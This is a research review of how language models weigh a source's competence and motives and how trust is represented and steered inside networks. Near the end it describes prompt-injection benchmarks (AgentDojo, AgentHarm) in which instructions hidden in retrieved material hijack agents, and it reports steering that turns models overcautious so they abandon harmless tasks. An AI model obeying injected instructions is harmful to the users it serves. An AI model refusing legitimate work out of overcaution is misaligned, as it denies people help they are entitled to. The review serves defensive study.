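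Agents with accurate trust scores also did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores, unless the prompt explained how to use the scores in decisions. That explanation raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points. Without it, agents may have become less willing to depend on the saboteur, as the 1995 framework predicts, but not known how to respond. A deal needs four votes, so a saboteur and one hard bargainer can block it. Finding the saboteur therefore helps an agent only if it also writes proposals that the other three parties will accept.

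## Whether models weigh a source's competence and motives

A partner often only recommends something or states a fact, and the model has to decide whether to believe it. Judging testimony is a better test of the 1995 framework than rating a described person. In Lerman and Dover's loan scenario, a model could lend more to an honest baker just because "honest" is a favourable word. With testimony, a researcher can keep the wording of the message the same and change only what the source knows or stands to gain. The researcher can then compare the model's response with probability theory, which specifies how much each message should change a rational listener's belief under stated assumptions.

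### Two advisers

Suppose a homeowner is choosing between boilers A and B and initially thinks each is equally likely to be better. A heating engineer can tell which is better 90 per cent of the time, but the maker of boiler A pays her a commission on every sale. A neighbour can tell 70 per cent of the time and earns nothing either way.

If the neighbour says what he thinks, the boiler he names has a 70 per cent chance of being better. For the engineer, we need an assumption about how the commission affects her. Let h be the chance that she gives her real opinion, and suppose that otherwise she recommends A whatever she thinks. When A is better, she recommends it with probability 0.9h + (1 − h). When B is better, she still recommends A with probability 0.1h + (1 − h). Therefore

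chance that A is better if she recommends A = (1 − 0.1h) ÷ (2 − h)

| Recommendation | Chance that the named boiler is better | Change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour names either boiler | 70% | +20 points |
| Engineer names A, always sincere (h = 1) | 90% | +40 points |
| Engineer names A, sincere two times in three | 70% | +20 points |
| Engineer names A, sincere half the time | 63% | +13 points |
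| Engineer names A, never sincere (h = 0) | 50% | none |
| Engineer names B | 90% | +40 points |

The engineer's recommendation of A is weaker evidence than the neighbour's once h falls below two-thirds. But her recommendation of B deserves full weight, because it costs her the commission and she would make it only if she meant it. A listener who discounted all her advice would therefore undervalue her recommendation of B. If she is sincere half the time, her errors are independent of the neighbour's, and she recommends A while the neighbour recommends B, then B has a 57 per cent chance of being better.

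Competence also matters less when the source is less likely to be sincere. Raising the engineer's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent adds 20 points to the value of her recommendation of A if she is always sincere, but only about 7 points if she is sincere half the time.

The 90 per cent has to be how often her private opinion is right. If her past recommendations of A, made while earning the commission, had proved right 90 per cent of the time, that record would already include any effect of the money, and the homeowner should not discount it further.

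In the framework's terms, the 90 per cent measures the engineer's ability, while h depends on her benevolence and integrity. She might resist the commission because she cares about this homeowner or because she refuses to mislead anyone, and the calculation is the same either way. A rational listener therefore needs to estimate competence and sincerity separately, but needs to distinguish benevolence from integrity only when doing so helps predict sincerity. For example, an engineer who is honest with her brother out of affection may not be honest with a stranger.

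### Advice from people with something to gain

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the habit of checking information and its source, and they distinguish vigilance about a source's competence from vigilance about its motives. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested vigilance about motives in three experiments.

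One was a guessing game in which a player looks at a picture and guesses how many more blue circles than yellow ones it contains. A second player guesses from a harder picture with the same answer, then sees a number from the first player and may revise the guess. The number is either advice, which may be dishonest, or the first player's actual guess, which the second player has "spied". The first player has the easier picture in both cases, so only the motive behind the number differs.

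Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards another player's guess when they spied it than when the player offered it as advice. They also moved further when the two players shared their winnings than when they competed. However, when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60 per cent of the way towards the other player's guess, whereas people moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards a spied guess.

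The main experiment varied who gave the advice and how much they gained from it. Someone recommends a credit card, a drug or a house. The person recommending the card is a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The model rates the card from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rates how much each person cares about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to that person. Wu and colleagues put these ratings into a rational theory of advice, in which an adviser considers

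benevolence × listener's gain + (1 − benevolence) × adviser's gain

and is more likely to recommend the card when the total is higher. Suppose the card is $30 worse for the listener than another card, and a friend has a benevolence of 0.8. With a bonus of $100, the total is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 100 = −4, so the friend has a slight reason not to recommend it. With a bonus of $1,000, the total is 176. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to how good the card probably is, and should learn much less from it when the bonus is $1,000.

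The answers of four large models, including GPT-4o, correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.79 to 0.91 and with people's answers at 0.92 to 0.94. Models trained to reason at length did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini correlated with the theory at about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 correlated with it at 0.79 when the adviser spoke to the model directly, but at −0.14 when a user described the advice and asked for the model's opinion. All of these models are now old, so current reasoning models may not have this weakness.

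A high correlation shows that a model's ratings rise and fall with a rational listener's, but not that they change by the same amount. A model whose rating fell from 70 to 68 as the bonus grew could correlate perfectly with a rational listener whose rating fell from 70 to 40. Each model also rated all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus in one conversation, which made it obvious what was changing.

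#### Real advertisements

The fit almost disappeared when Wu and colleagues tested models on transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated each product's quality, the value of the deal to the channel and how much the channel cared about its viewers. The models' quality ratings correlated with the rational theory's predictions at between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but never above 0.31. The fit was generally better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest quarter.

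Wu and colleagues conclude that models are less vigilant in realistic settings, partly because other details distract them. That is plausible, since a reminder about motives helped, but the low correlations do not show that the models believed the advertisements. Every speaker in this dataset had a sponsor, so motives varied much less than in the credit-card scenario. The rational theory also does not account for the product descriptions in the transcripts, so a listener who rated a product higher for its free trial would fit the theory worse without being gullible. Wu and colleagues did not compare the models with people on this task either. A clearer test would show models the same product description with and without a disclosure that the speaker was paid.

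### Labels on identical text

A label can change the apparent source of a text without mentioning money or skill. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, took answers to health questions, some by human professionals and some by GPT-4o, and labelled each as "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", whether or not the label was true. Forty people without medical training and eight models rated how far they trusted the answers on a five-point scale. People's average ratings were:

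| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

All eight models also gave higher ratings to answers labelled human, and most of these differences were statistically significant. People rated answers about 0.13 points higher when they were labelled human, but 0.23 points higher when GPT-4o had actually written them. The models also preferred GPT-4o's answers. Labelling an answer as AI therefore lowered people's trust in the kind of answer they otherwise trusted more.

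This is good evidence that a source label can affect a model's stated trust, but it is hard to connect with the framework because the label raises concerns about ability, benevolence and perhaps integrity all at once. A reader might mark down an AI's answer because AI makes mistakes, because it does not care about patients, or because nobody is accountable for it. Using the label is not necessarily a bias, since a reader who cannot check medical advice has good reason to consider who wrote it.

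In six openly available models, Sun and colleagues also measured attention, which is how heavily a network draws on each part of its input. The models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, and more to a human label than to an AI label. But a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]", received the most attention, so attention to a label is not a measure of trust in the source.

Labels seem to matter less when a reader can judge the text directly. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people and three models judged comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more easily fooled by fallacies labelled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, while the models' judgements stayed comparatively stable. Two of the three models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also in Sun and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that a model can spot a fallacy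 in the comment itself, so the label adds little. A health answer gives a reader less to check, so the label may matter more.

A source's credibility may also affect whether models object to what the source says. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer an explanation of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation, in linguistics, means going along with what a speaker takes for granted. If someone asks how many days to stop taking insulin during a fast, a listener who answers with a number has accepted that stopping is safe. According to Chu and Huang, the study examines how a source's credibility and the framing of a belief affect models' vigilance. Someone asking the insulin question is probably sincere, so a vigilant model would have to doubt the person's knowledge rather than their motives.

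### Choosing between sources that disagree

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources gave contradictory reports. The prompt stated how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. They then swapped only the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had the better record.

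| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

All six models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but this knowledge decided all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. Asking only which source is more reliable would therefore have made these two models look alike. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether several reports rested on separate evidence, which is also sensible. Some smaller models were heavily and unreasonably influenced by which report came first in the text.

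The size of the effect does not show how strongly a model believed the better source. A model that thought one report 51 per cent likely to be true and the other 49 per cent would still choose the first every time, and would choose the other after the swap. Zhang and colleagues would need to ask GPT-6 Sol for probabilities to find out whether it gives a good record the right weight.

Their interventions changed this behaviour in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Merely restating the facts increased the effect of the sources' records. When the prompt included an organized record of the evidence, adding an explicit principle for weighing it increased the effect by a further 39 and 47 percentage points. How much these models used the information therefore depended heavily on how the prompt presented it.

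#### When repetition beats credibility

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied sources with no stated track record. They showed 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality, and measured how naming the tables' sources changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users.

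These preferences are reasonable, but they don't separate competence from motive. A civil registry usually knows where someone was born and has little reason to lie about it. Older research on people has the same problem. In a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss, which Schuster and colleagues cite, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer presumably knew more about the physics, but Americans also had reason to suspect *Pravda*'s motives.

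Repetition could reverse the models' preference for official sources. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, all 13 models sided with them against the government. Showing one user's table twice moved the preference by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for two users. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the preference moved by only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. The models responded mostly to the number of copies, although a second copy adds evidence only if it comes from an independent source.

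Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources were more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model stated the opposite preference to the one its choices had shown, another case in which stated trust did not match behaviour.

#### The appearance of expertise

A source can also seem competent because of how it writes. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed six models in workplace chats where four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst says 49 per cent while the other three estimates average about 82. The analyst's message gives either the bare figure, a sound description of the method, or that description with statistics. Sometimes the statistics are impossible, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts, when about 2 points would be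 normal.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means the model adopts the others' average and 1 means it adopts the analyst's figure. Across three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Yet when Opus reviewed only the retention claim, it identified the impossible margin every time. Describing a method greatly increased the analyst's influence on all six models, so they do respond to signs of competence, but they did not check whether the numbers supported that impression.

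Pradhan and Goley report that warnings made models sceptical of everything, not just the false statistics. But when given a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, Opus and GPT-5.4 lost much more trust in impossible statistics than in valid ones. Opus's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's scores fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and from 0.58 to 0.54, respectively.

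### Separate qualities or a single estimate

A model might only estimate how likely a message is to be true, rather than weigh the framework's three qualities separately. But as the boiler example shows, even a listener who wants only a single probability has to consider the engineer's skill and her commission separately. Finding that both affect a model's answer would therefore not show whether the model weighs the three qualities or only estimates a probability.

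The evidence reasonably supports separate roles for competence and motive. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, everyone recommending the credit card had researched it and everyone recommending the drug was a doctor, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain why the models' ratings changed with the payment. The models Pradhan and Goley tested gave an analyst more weight for describing a sound method, even though what the analyst stood to gain stayed the same. But the two studies used different models and tasks. None of these experiments varied competence and motive together while keeping the message the same, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a complete test would need to include both.

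No comparable evidence supports separating benevolence from integrity. Wu and colleagues varied how much the adviser cared about the listener, but not whether the adviser had principles. The track records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios do not separate honesty from skill either, because a source that is wrong one time in ten may be careless or lying. A model needs only a single estimate of each source's reliability to follow such a record.

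At best, some models estimate a source's reliability well when the prompt states the relevant facts plainly. Other features of the text can overwhelm that estimate, so a single accurate estimate does not describe the models well either. Models can be swayed by copies of the same table, and Buyl and colleagues found that friendly small talk makes them easier to persuade, though neither makes a claim more likely to be true.

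Researchers could test this more directly with the two advisers by varying the engineer's accuracy, whether she earns a commission on A, and which boiler she recommends. A model that weighs motives properly should discount her advice when she recommends A but not when she recommends B, while one that merely treats "commission" as an unfavourable word would discount it in both cases.

To test whether motive matters beyond its effect on accuracy, we could state in the prompt that, even with the commission, the engineer's recommendations of A have proved right 70 per cent of the time, the same as the neighbour's. A listener with a single estimate of each source's reliability would then give their advice equal weight, while one who also cared about integrity might still prefer the neighbour's. Varying whether the engineer advises her brother or a stranger would also separate benevolence from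 integrity. Her advice to the stranger should carry less weight than her advice to her brother if the prompt describes her as honest only with people she loves, but the same weight if it describes her as honest on principle.

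## What trust consists of inside the model

A model that discounts a paid adviser may have judged the adviser's skill and honesty separately, or it may only have estimated the chance that the advice is right. The model's outputs can't always show which it did. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations between the description of the adviser and the decision.

### From a description to a loan

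Suppose a user describes a baker who is very good at her trade but often breaks her word, then asks how much to lend her. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers. The list for "breaks" is initially the same whether she breaks promises or eggs. Each layer then adds to every token's list, partly through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After a few layers, the list for "word" can reflect a broken promise. Later layers can combine this with information about the baker's skill and the question of how much to lend.

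Where the answer begins, the network turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. If "5" had a score of 1, "40" had a score of 2 and no other token mattered, then

probability of "40" = e² ÷ (e¹ + e²) = 73 per cent

Anything in the description that affects the loan must do so through these activations. But people cannot read the activations directly, as *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) points out, and none of the numbers has a label such as "integrity".

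### Concept vectors, probes and steering

Researchers can find out what activations represent by comparing them across two sets of texts. If a network had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for stories about honest borrowers and (1, 2) for stories about dishonest ones, subtracting the second pair from the first would give a concept vector for honesty, (2, −1). If stories about trusting lenders averaged (4, 2) and stories about distrustful lenders averaged (1, 1), the concept vector for trust would be (3, 1).

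Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

(2 × 3 + (−1) × 1) ÷ (√5 × √10) = 0.71

In this tiny network, the difference between honest and dishonest borrowers looks a lot like the difference between trusting and distrustful lenders. In a real network with 4,096 activations, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.71 would mean that the two vectors were related.

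A linear probe predicts a label from a model's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding the results and comparing the total with a cutoff. With weights of (2, −1), the average story about an honest borrower scores 5 and the average story about a dishonest one scores 0, so a cutoff of 2.5 separates them. If a story about a new borrower produces activations of (2.5, 1), it scores 4, and the probe classifies her as honest. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones.

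Steering can test whether the network uses what it represents, which neither a cosine nor a probe shows. It adds a concept vector to the activations while the network runs. Adding (2, −1) to a dishonest borrower's (1, 2), for example, gives (3, 1), the average for honest borrowers. If the loan then rises although the prompt is the same, the change in the activations caused the increase.

### Five theories and one trust vector

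Debnath and colleagues used concept vectors to test which theory of trust best matches the activations of GPT-J-6B. They had GPT-4o write one-sentence stories about Katherine and Alice, two engineers on the same software team. For each concept, 100 stories showed it and 100 showed its opposite. In the trust stories, Katherine trusts or distrusts Alice, and in the ability stories, Alice is able or unable. To get each concept's vector, Debnath and colleagues ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, averaged the activations over all tokens and layers, and subtracted one set's average from the other's.

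They then listed the concepts each of the five theories connects with trust, and averaged the concepts' cosines with the trust vector. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory had the highest average, 0.73, and the 1995 framework had the lowest, 0.45. Of the framework's three qualities, ability had a cosine of 0.86, integrity 0.56 and benevolence −0.14. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-J-6B represents trust as closely related to skill and not at all to good will.

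But the ranking depends on very few numbers. The list for the 1995 framework has nine concepts, and only benevolence and risk (−0.85) have negative cosines. Without those two, its average is 0.72, which removes nearly all of the gap. McKnight and colleagues' list also includes benevolence, and without it their theory would move from fourth place to first:

| Theory | Published average | Without benevolence and risk | Concepts above 0.6 |
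|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.73 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.83 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.72 | 5 of 9 |

Dropping only the concepts that count against one theory would be unfair. If we drop the two lowest cosines from every list, the 1995 framework is still last with 0.72, while the other four theories score 0.84 or 0.85. We therefore need a specific reason to doubt the figures for benevolence and risk, and the prompts behind them provide one.

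The prompt for risk specified a story in which Katherine "is willing to take risk to help Alice". In Mayer and colleagues' theory, a trustor takes a risk by depending on the trustee, for example when Katherine releases Alice's code without checking it. Taking a risk for Alice's benefit is closer to loyalty or self-sacrifice, and Katherine might do it for a colleague she doesn't trust. So the figure of −0.85 is weak evidence for or against the theory.

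The prompt for benevolence is closer to the theory. In the positive stories, Alice kindly helps Katherine and expects nothing in return, and in the negative ones she harms Katherine out of spite. But Debnath and colleagues also test willingness, a concept from Castelfranchi and Falcone, using stories in which Alice is willing or unwilling to help Katherine finish her work. The willing Alice acts nearly the same as she does in the positive benevolence stories, yet willingness has a cosine of 0.89 with trust. Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J-6B does not encode the link between benevolence and trust as the theory describes it. A simpler explanation is that the result depends on the wording, perhaps on whether the opposite of helping is spite or reluctance. They could test this with ten different prompts for each concept. If the cosines for one concept varied as much as those for different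 concepts, the ranking would mean very little.

The choice of concepts also affects the averages. The 1995 framework's list includes confidence, cooperation and predictability, which Mayer and colleagues discuss mainly to distinguish them from trust. These three raise the framework's average, with cosines between 0.71 and 0.92. Its three core qualities alone average 0.42, compared with 0.82 for Castelfranchi and Falcone's competence, willingness and predictability. If benevolence had the same cosine as willingness, the core qualities would average 0.77.

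#### Is it only a pleasant tone?

The high cosines may also have little to do with trust. Suppose the first of three activations tracks how pleasant a story is, and the vectors for honesty and skill are (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.94, but it drops to 0 if the first number is removed. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a real case of such overlap, in which the vectors for warmth and sycophancy were correlated and steering a model away from sycophancy alone also made it less warm.

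Debnath and colleagues' threshold for a close match does not rule out this explanation. They set it at 0.6 because about a fifth of the pairs among 60 general concepts, such as happiness, peace and anger, had higher cosines. About half of these pairs consist of two pleasant or two unpleasant concepts, so a concept could pass the threshold just by being pleasant. Expectation and dependency, the two fairly neutral concepts, have cosines of only 0.22 and 0.18 with trust, which also suggests that tone matters.

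Tone can't explain everything, because kindness is as pleasant as anything on the list but has a negative cosine. Some other property of the stories, such as length or sentence structure, may also have affected the vectors. Debnath and colleagues could test the effect of tone by removing the general difference between pleasant and unpleasant stories from every vector and recalculating the cosines.

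Even perfect cosine similarities would not test the theories' main claims. In the 1995 framework, perceived ability causes trust, and a cause need not resemble its effect. The vectors for infection and fever might be similar because the two words often occur together, but their cosine would not show which causes the other. GPT-J-6B also only processed stories about Katherine's trust, which it could do without trusting anyone. It is a small 2021 model without the post-training that produces an assistant, so these results may not apply to the models banks use now.

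### Signals of trustworthiness in product reviews

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, studied newer models that were themselves judging whether to believe someone. They used 1,400 accounts people had written about products they bought, and readers' ratings of how trustworthy each account seemed. They asked versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters to rate each account's trustworthiness as high or low. They recorded the activations just before the answer and trained a separate probe on each attention head.

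The best probe of a single attention head predicted the readers' judgement correctly 66.5 per cent of the time in Llama (layer 24), 61.8 per cent in Qwen (layer 25) and 66.9 per cent in Mistral (layer 32). When Yeo and colleagues probed the full activations that each layer passes on, accuracy peaked at about layers 18 to 24. This suggests that the signal comes from combining information across an account and not just from individual words.

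The accuracies are modest, and choosing the best of many probes inflates them. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, and each probe's test set had about 280 accounts. If half of the accounts were trustworthy, a useless probe would average 50 per cent accuracy, but the best of 1,000 could reach about 60 per cent by luck. The signals in Llama and Mistral are therefore probably real, while the one in Qwen is less certain.

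Llama's answers matched the readers' ratings only 56.8 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than its best probe. After Yeo and colleagues trained it on the ratings, its answers matched 66.9 per cent of the time. In all three models, this training left the signal in much the same layers and made it somewhat clearer. Llama may have contained useful information about trustworthiness that it did not fully use until this training.

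Yeo and colleagues attribute the original signal to pretraining, but all three models had been through post-training. The prompt also asked for a judgement of trustworthiness, so the activations just before the answer may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. To trace the signal to pretraining, they would need to probe versions of the models without post-training, using a prompt that does not mention trust.

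#### Fairness, certainty and accountability

Yeo and colleagues also trained probes to predict how the writers had viewed their own experiences. The probes did especially well for fairness, certainty and the writers' own accountability for what happened, and worse for difficulty and disgust. Yeo and colleagues see this as evidence that models represent trustworthiness in a psychologically coherent way, because the first three appraisals matter to human trust.

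That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Each probe has its own labels, so a network could represent fairness and trustworthiness equally clearly without any connection between them. The comparison also relies on F1 scores, which depend on how common each label is. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. If 80 per cent of experiences were fair, a probe that always predicted "fair" would get an F1 of 0.89.

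The link to the 1995 framework is even weaker, because none of these labels directly measures the reviewer's own ability, benevolence or integrity. Fairness, though it sounds like integrity, describes how fair the reviewer found the experience, so an honest reviewer may write about a very unfair refund policy.

#### Separate impressions of warmth and competence

*Artificial Impressions* comes closer to the framework because it uses separate probes for how warm and how competent the writer of a message seems. Competence resembles ability and warmth resembles benevolence, but integrity has no clear counterpart. In real conversations, the competence probe predicted how cautiously three models would word their answers. The expected number of hedging terms was between 50 and 69 per cent lower at the highest competence score than at the lowest, after controlling for warmth and the lengths of the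 message and answer. Warmth was associated with less hedging in one model, more in another and no clear change in the third.

This is evidence that signals resembling ability and benevolence can play different roles. But people who write in a less competent style may also ask different questions, some of which call for more hedging. The experiment did not change the activations, so it cannot show that the impression of the writer caused the cautious wording.

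When asked directly for their impression of the user, the same models usually answered "warm" and "competent", whatever the message was like, and were right only about half the time. Versions without post-training did not necessarily favour positive answers. Post-training may therefore make a model's stated impression of a user less informative, even when its activations distinguish users quite well.

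### Whether a signal reaches the decision

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) reports that a signal that was clearly present did not always affect what a model did. Four models each played 144 simple games in which two players choose between two actions. Game theory recommends one action in each game. Ferraz and colleagues calculated how much higher this action's average payoff would be than the other's if the opponent chose at random, and called this difference the incentive.

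Probes could detect from the activations of all four models whether the incentive favoured the recommended action. But a strong incentive might produce both a strong signal and a predictable choice, even if the signal did not affect the choice. So Ferraz and colleagues held the true incentive constant and checked whether the remaining variation in the signal still predicted the model's choice. It clearly did only in the post-trained version of Qwen2.5, which chose the recommended action about 5 percentage points more often when the signal was one standard deviation stronger.

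The version of Qwen2.5 without post-training made almost the same choices, but its signal was not related to them in that way. Post-training can therefore change how a model reaches a decision without much changing the decision. Two models might likewise match each other's loans to every baker, even though an impression of the baker's integrity affected only one model's loans.

The probes could not detect the opponent's incentive better than chance, yet a trustor often has to consider what the other party would gain by cheating. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, so the result does not prove that the models ignored their opponents. Still, a model that chose sensibly without this information would be responding to its own payoffs rather than trusting its opponent.

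### Steering models in dictator and trust games

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of generosity in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave it two prompts for the dictator game, identical except that one called the player "generous" and the other "selfish". On average, the model gave away 49.1 per cent of the money as the generous player and 22.1 per cent as the selfish one.

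Zhang and colleagues compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the activations. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two prompts, then used activation patching, which replaces the values of certain features under one prompt with their values under the other.

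Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning tasks than on tasks about sentiment or stereotypes. Setting these features to their "selfish" values while keeping the "generous" prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Making the same change to the same number of less relevant features reduced it by 0.6 points. Features connected with words such as "split", "equal" and "zero" had a substantial effect on giving, while those connected with emotional words had little. So general tone does not explain the model's choices well, at least in this game.

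Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a steering vector and added it while the model played other games with a neutral prompt. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and steering towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model produce larger or smaller numbers.

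The vector came from the dictator game, in which the other player can return nothing, yet steering with it more than doubled the amount the model sent in the trust game. This is causal evidence for Cox's concern that a large transfer may express generosity rather than trust. Without steering, the model gave away 46.4 per cent in the dictator game, far more than it sent in the trust game. Cox's method, which subtracts the dictator game transfer from the trust game transfer, would therefore give it a negative amount of trust. The model probably treated the dictator game as a question about fair shares and the trust game as a question about investment.

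#### Being generous and expecting generosity

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to separate a player's own generosity from what it expects of others. Persona vectors are concept vectors for character traits. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to emphasize either other people's needs or self-interest, then built an altruism vector from its answers. Adding this vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting it had weaker effects, and strong subtraction increased gifts. Selfishness may therefore not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations.

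They built another vector from answers that were optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism. When the model had to predict how much another player would give it, this vector changed the prediction more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. The activations thus seem to represent the model's own generosity partly separately from other people's, the distinction a test of trust needs.

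Sun and Zhang tested the expectation vector only on predictions, so we don't know whether it affects decisions to rely on someone. They could add it while the model plays the trustor in a trust game and then the dictator in a dictator game. If the vector represents an expectation that the model uses, adding it should raise transfers only in the trust game.

Their forgiveness experiment also shows why researchers have to measure choices as well as words. In a trust game after a betrayal, steering the model towards forgiveness made its language more forgiving but reduced the amount it sent. It talked about rebuilding confidence with a cautious transfer of around $30. A researcher who scored only the language would have concluded that the model had become more willing to trust.

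Steering can also change a model's attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues used it to change how readily Llama 3.3-70B chose a lottery over a certain payment. They found that steering usually outperformed simple instructions to adopt a character, but its advantage shrank when the prompts contained worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers could steer a model this way in the trust game to see how much of the transfer depends on its attitude to risk.

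### Steering an assistant's trust in its user

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) tests trust itself most directly. It adopts Mayer and colleagues' definition and treats an assistant as trusting its user when it acts on a claim it can't check. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 short conversations, each with a trusting and a distrustful reply. In one, a volunteer wants to overwrite a shared code repository and claims to have already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives the command, while the distrustful reply gives a safer version that stops if someone else has added new work. Both replies help the user, so distrust here does not mean refusal.

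Instead of subtracting averages, Lasnier and colleagues trained a vector for every layer to change how likely each reply was. A simplified form of their measure is

margin = log(trusting reply's probability after ÷ before) − log(distrustful reply's probability after ÷ before)

If adding the vectors doubles the probability of the trusting reply and halves the probability of the distrustful one, the margin is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. Training raises the margin when the network adds the vectors and lowers it when the network subtracts them. Training does not change the network's weights.

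Steering worked in both directions in all six models, which came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Another language model judged which replies were more trusting, and it agreed with human judgements about 78 per cent of the time. The vectors also affected tasks unlike the training conversations. In AgentDojo, a test that hides malicious instructions in material an agent retrieves, steering the largest Qwen model towards distrust cut the attack success rate from 33.6 to 7.1 per cent.

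#### Trust in a particular source

Another result fits the framework's idea that trust concerns a specific trustee. When Lasnier and colleagues applied the vectors only to the user's messages, attacks hidden in retrieved material did not become less successful, and in Qwen3.5-9B their success rate rose from 14.3 to 21.2 per cent. When they applied the vectors to the retrieved material too, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent. The vectors therefore seem to change how much the model relies on whatever source they are applied to, and not just make the whole agent more cautious.

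Strong steering can also make a model less useful. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, steering Llama 3.1-70B towards distrust cut its harmful score from 25.5 to 11.2 per cent. Its score on similar harmless tasks fell less, from 44.8 to 35.0 per cent. But in the smallest Olmo model, the harmful score fell from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent and the harmless score from 30.3 to 7.2 per cent. The Olmo model had mostly stopped completing tasks of either kind, so its lower harmful score is weak evidence that it distrusted harmful users in particular.

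Sycophancy is an alternative explanation, since a sycophantic assistant would also accept what a user says. In the three smaller models tested, the trust vectors were almost at right angles to the vectors for sycophancy and refusal. Steering with the sycophancy vector also changed most scores by less than 5 points. But this comparison favours trust because Lasnier and colleagues steered sycophancy at one layer and trust at every layer. In one set of tests on Qwen3.5-9B, steering trust at only one layer reduced the rate of harmful actions from 21.0 to 14.7 per cent, while steering it at every layer reduced the rate to 1.7 per cent.

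#### One behaviour, more than one direction

Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of vectors on the user's last message and another on the assistant's reply. Both sets changed how trusting the replies were, yet the cosines between the two sets ranged from only −0.06 to 0.17. One set may change how the network represents the user, while the other changes the kind of answer it writes. The study therefore did not find a single location for trust in the model.

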